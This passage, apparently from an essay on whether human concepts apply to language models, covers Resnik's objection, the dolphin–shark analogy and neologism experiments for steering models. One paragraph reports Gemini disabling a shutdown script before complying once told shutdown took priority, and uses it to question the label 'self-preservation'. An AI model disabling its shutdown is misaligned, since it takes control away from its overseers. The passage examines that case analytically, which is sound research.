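Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, raises a related objection to treating language models as models of the human mind. Taking Marr's three levels in turn, he thinks the claim is clearly false for the hardware, poorly motivated for the algorithm, and problematic even for what the system computes. He would call language models useful tools. As Futrell and Mahowald report it, he asks us to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and he sees no reason why anything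 in their heads should work as it does in ours. Dolphins find prey by echoes and sharks by sensing electric fields, so even a shared ability can rest on different mechanisms.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could examine. They might discover which of their assumptions about hunting apply only to dolphins. This is a good reason to study language models, but not a reason to expect human concepts to fit them. Researchers also disagree more widely about whether the models have human-like capacities or only match patterns. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace this dispute to old philosophical disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more experiments may not end it.

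They can settle smaller questions, though, because a human concept implies more than the behaviour it was used to explain. If Gemini disabled a shutdown script out of a desire to survive, it should have kept resisting when Google DeepMind made clear that the shutdown took priority. It complied, so "self-preservation" was the wrong word, even if it described the first result well. Likewise, someone who says that a car believed a pedestrian was giving way should expect it to slow down when the pedestrian keeps walking. Ascribing a belief is risky when people draw such further conclusions without testing them, which is easy to do because people constantly draw similar conclusions about one another and are usually right.

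### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people could invent better words if human words fit badly. They point out that people coin words whenever they need a new concept, and that a good word is specific enough to be useful and general enough to reuse. Some of the new words would teach people machine concepts, and others would teach machines human concepts.

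They tried the idea by adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They adjusted only the new word's numbers, using examples of the behaviour it was meant to stand for. A user could then put the word in an ordinary request. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain in plain English what such words meant to them, which is another kind of self-report. They tested the explanations by putting them in the request in place of the new word and checking whether the behaviour stayed the same. If it does, the explanation is accurate enough for that purpose, even if it doesn't sound sensible. Some explanations contained ordinary words that seem to a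 person unrelated to the concept but had much the same effect on the model as the new word.

These experiments have mostly taught models concepts that people already have, such as length or flattery. It is harder for people to learn a concept that a model has and they lack. They would need enough examples to pick up the meaning of a word for it, much as children learn "dog" without a definition, and would then have to use the word to predict what the model does in new cases. If the concept is anything like property S, which may be too complicated for anyone to grasp, they would have a word for it but still be unable to make those predictions.
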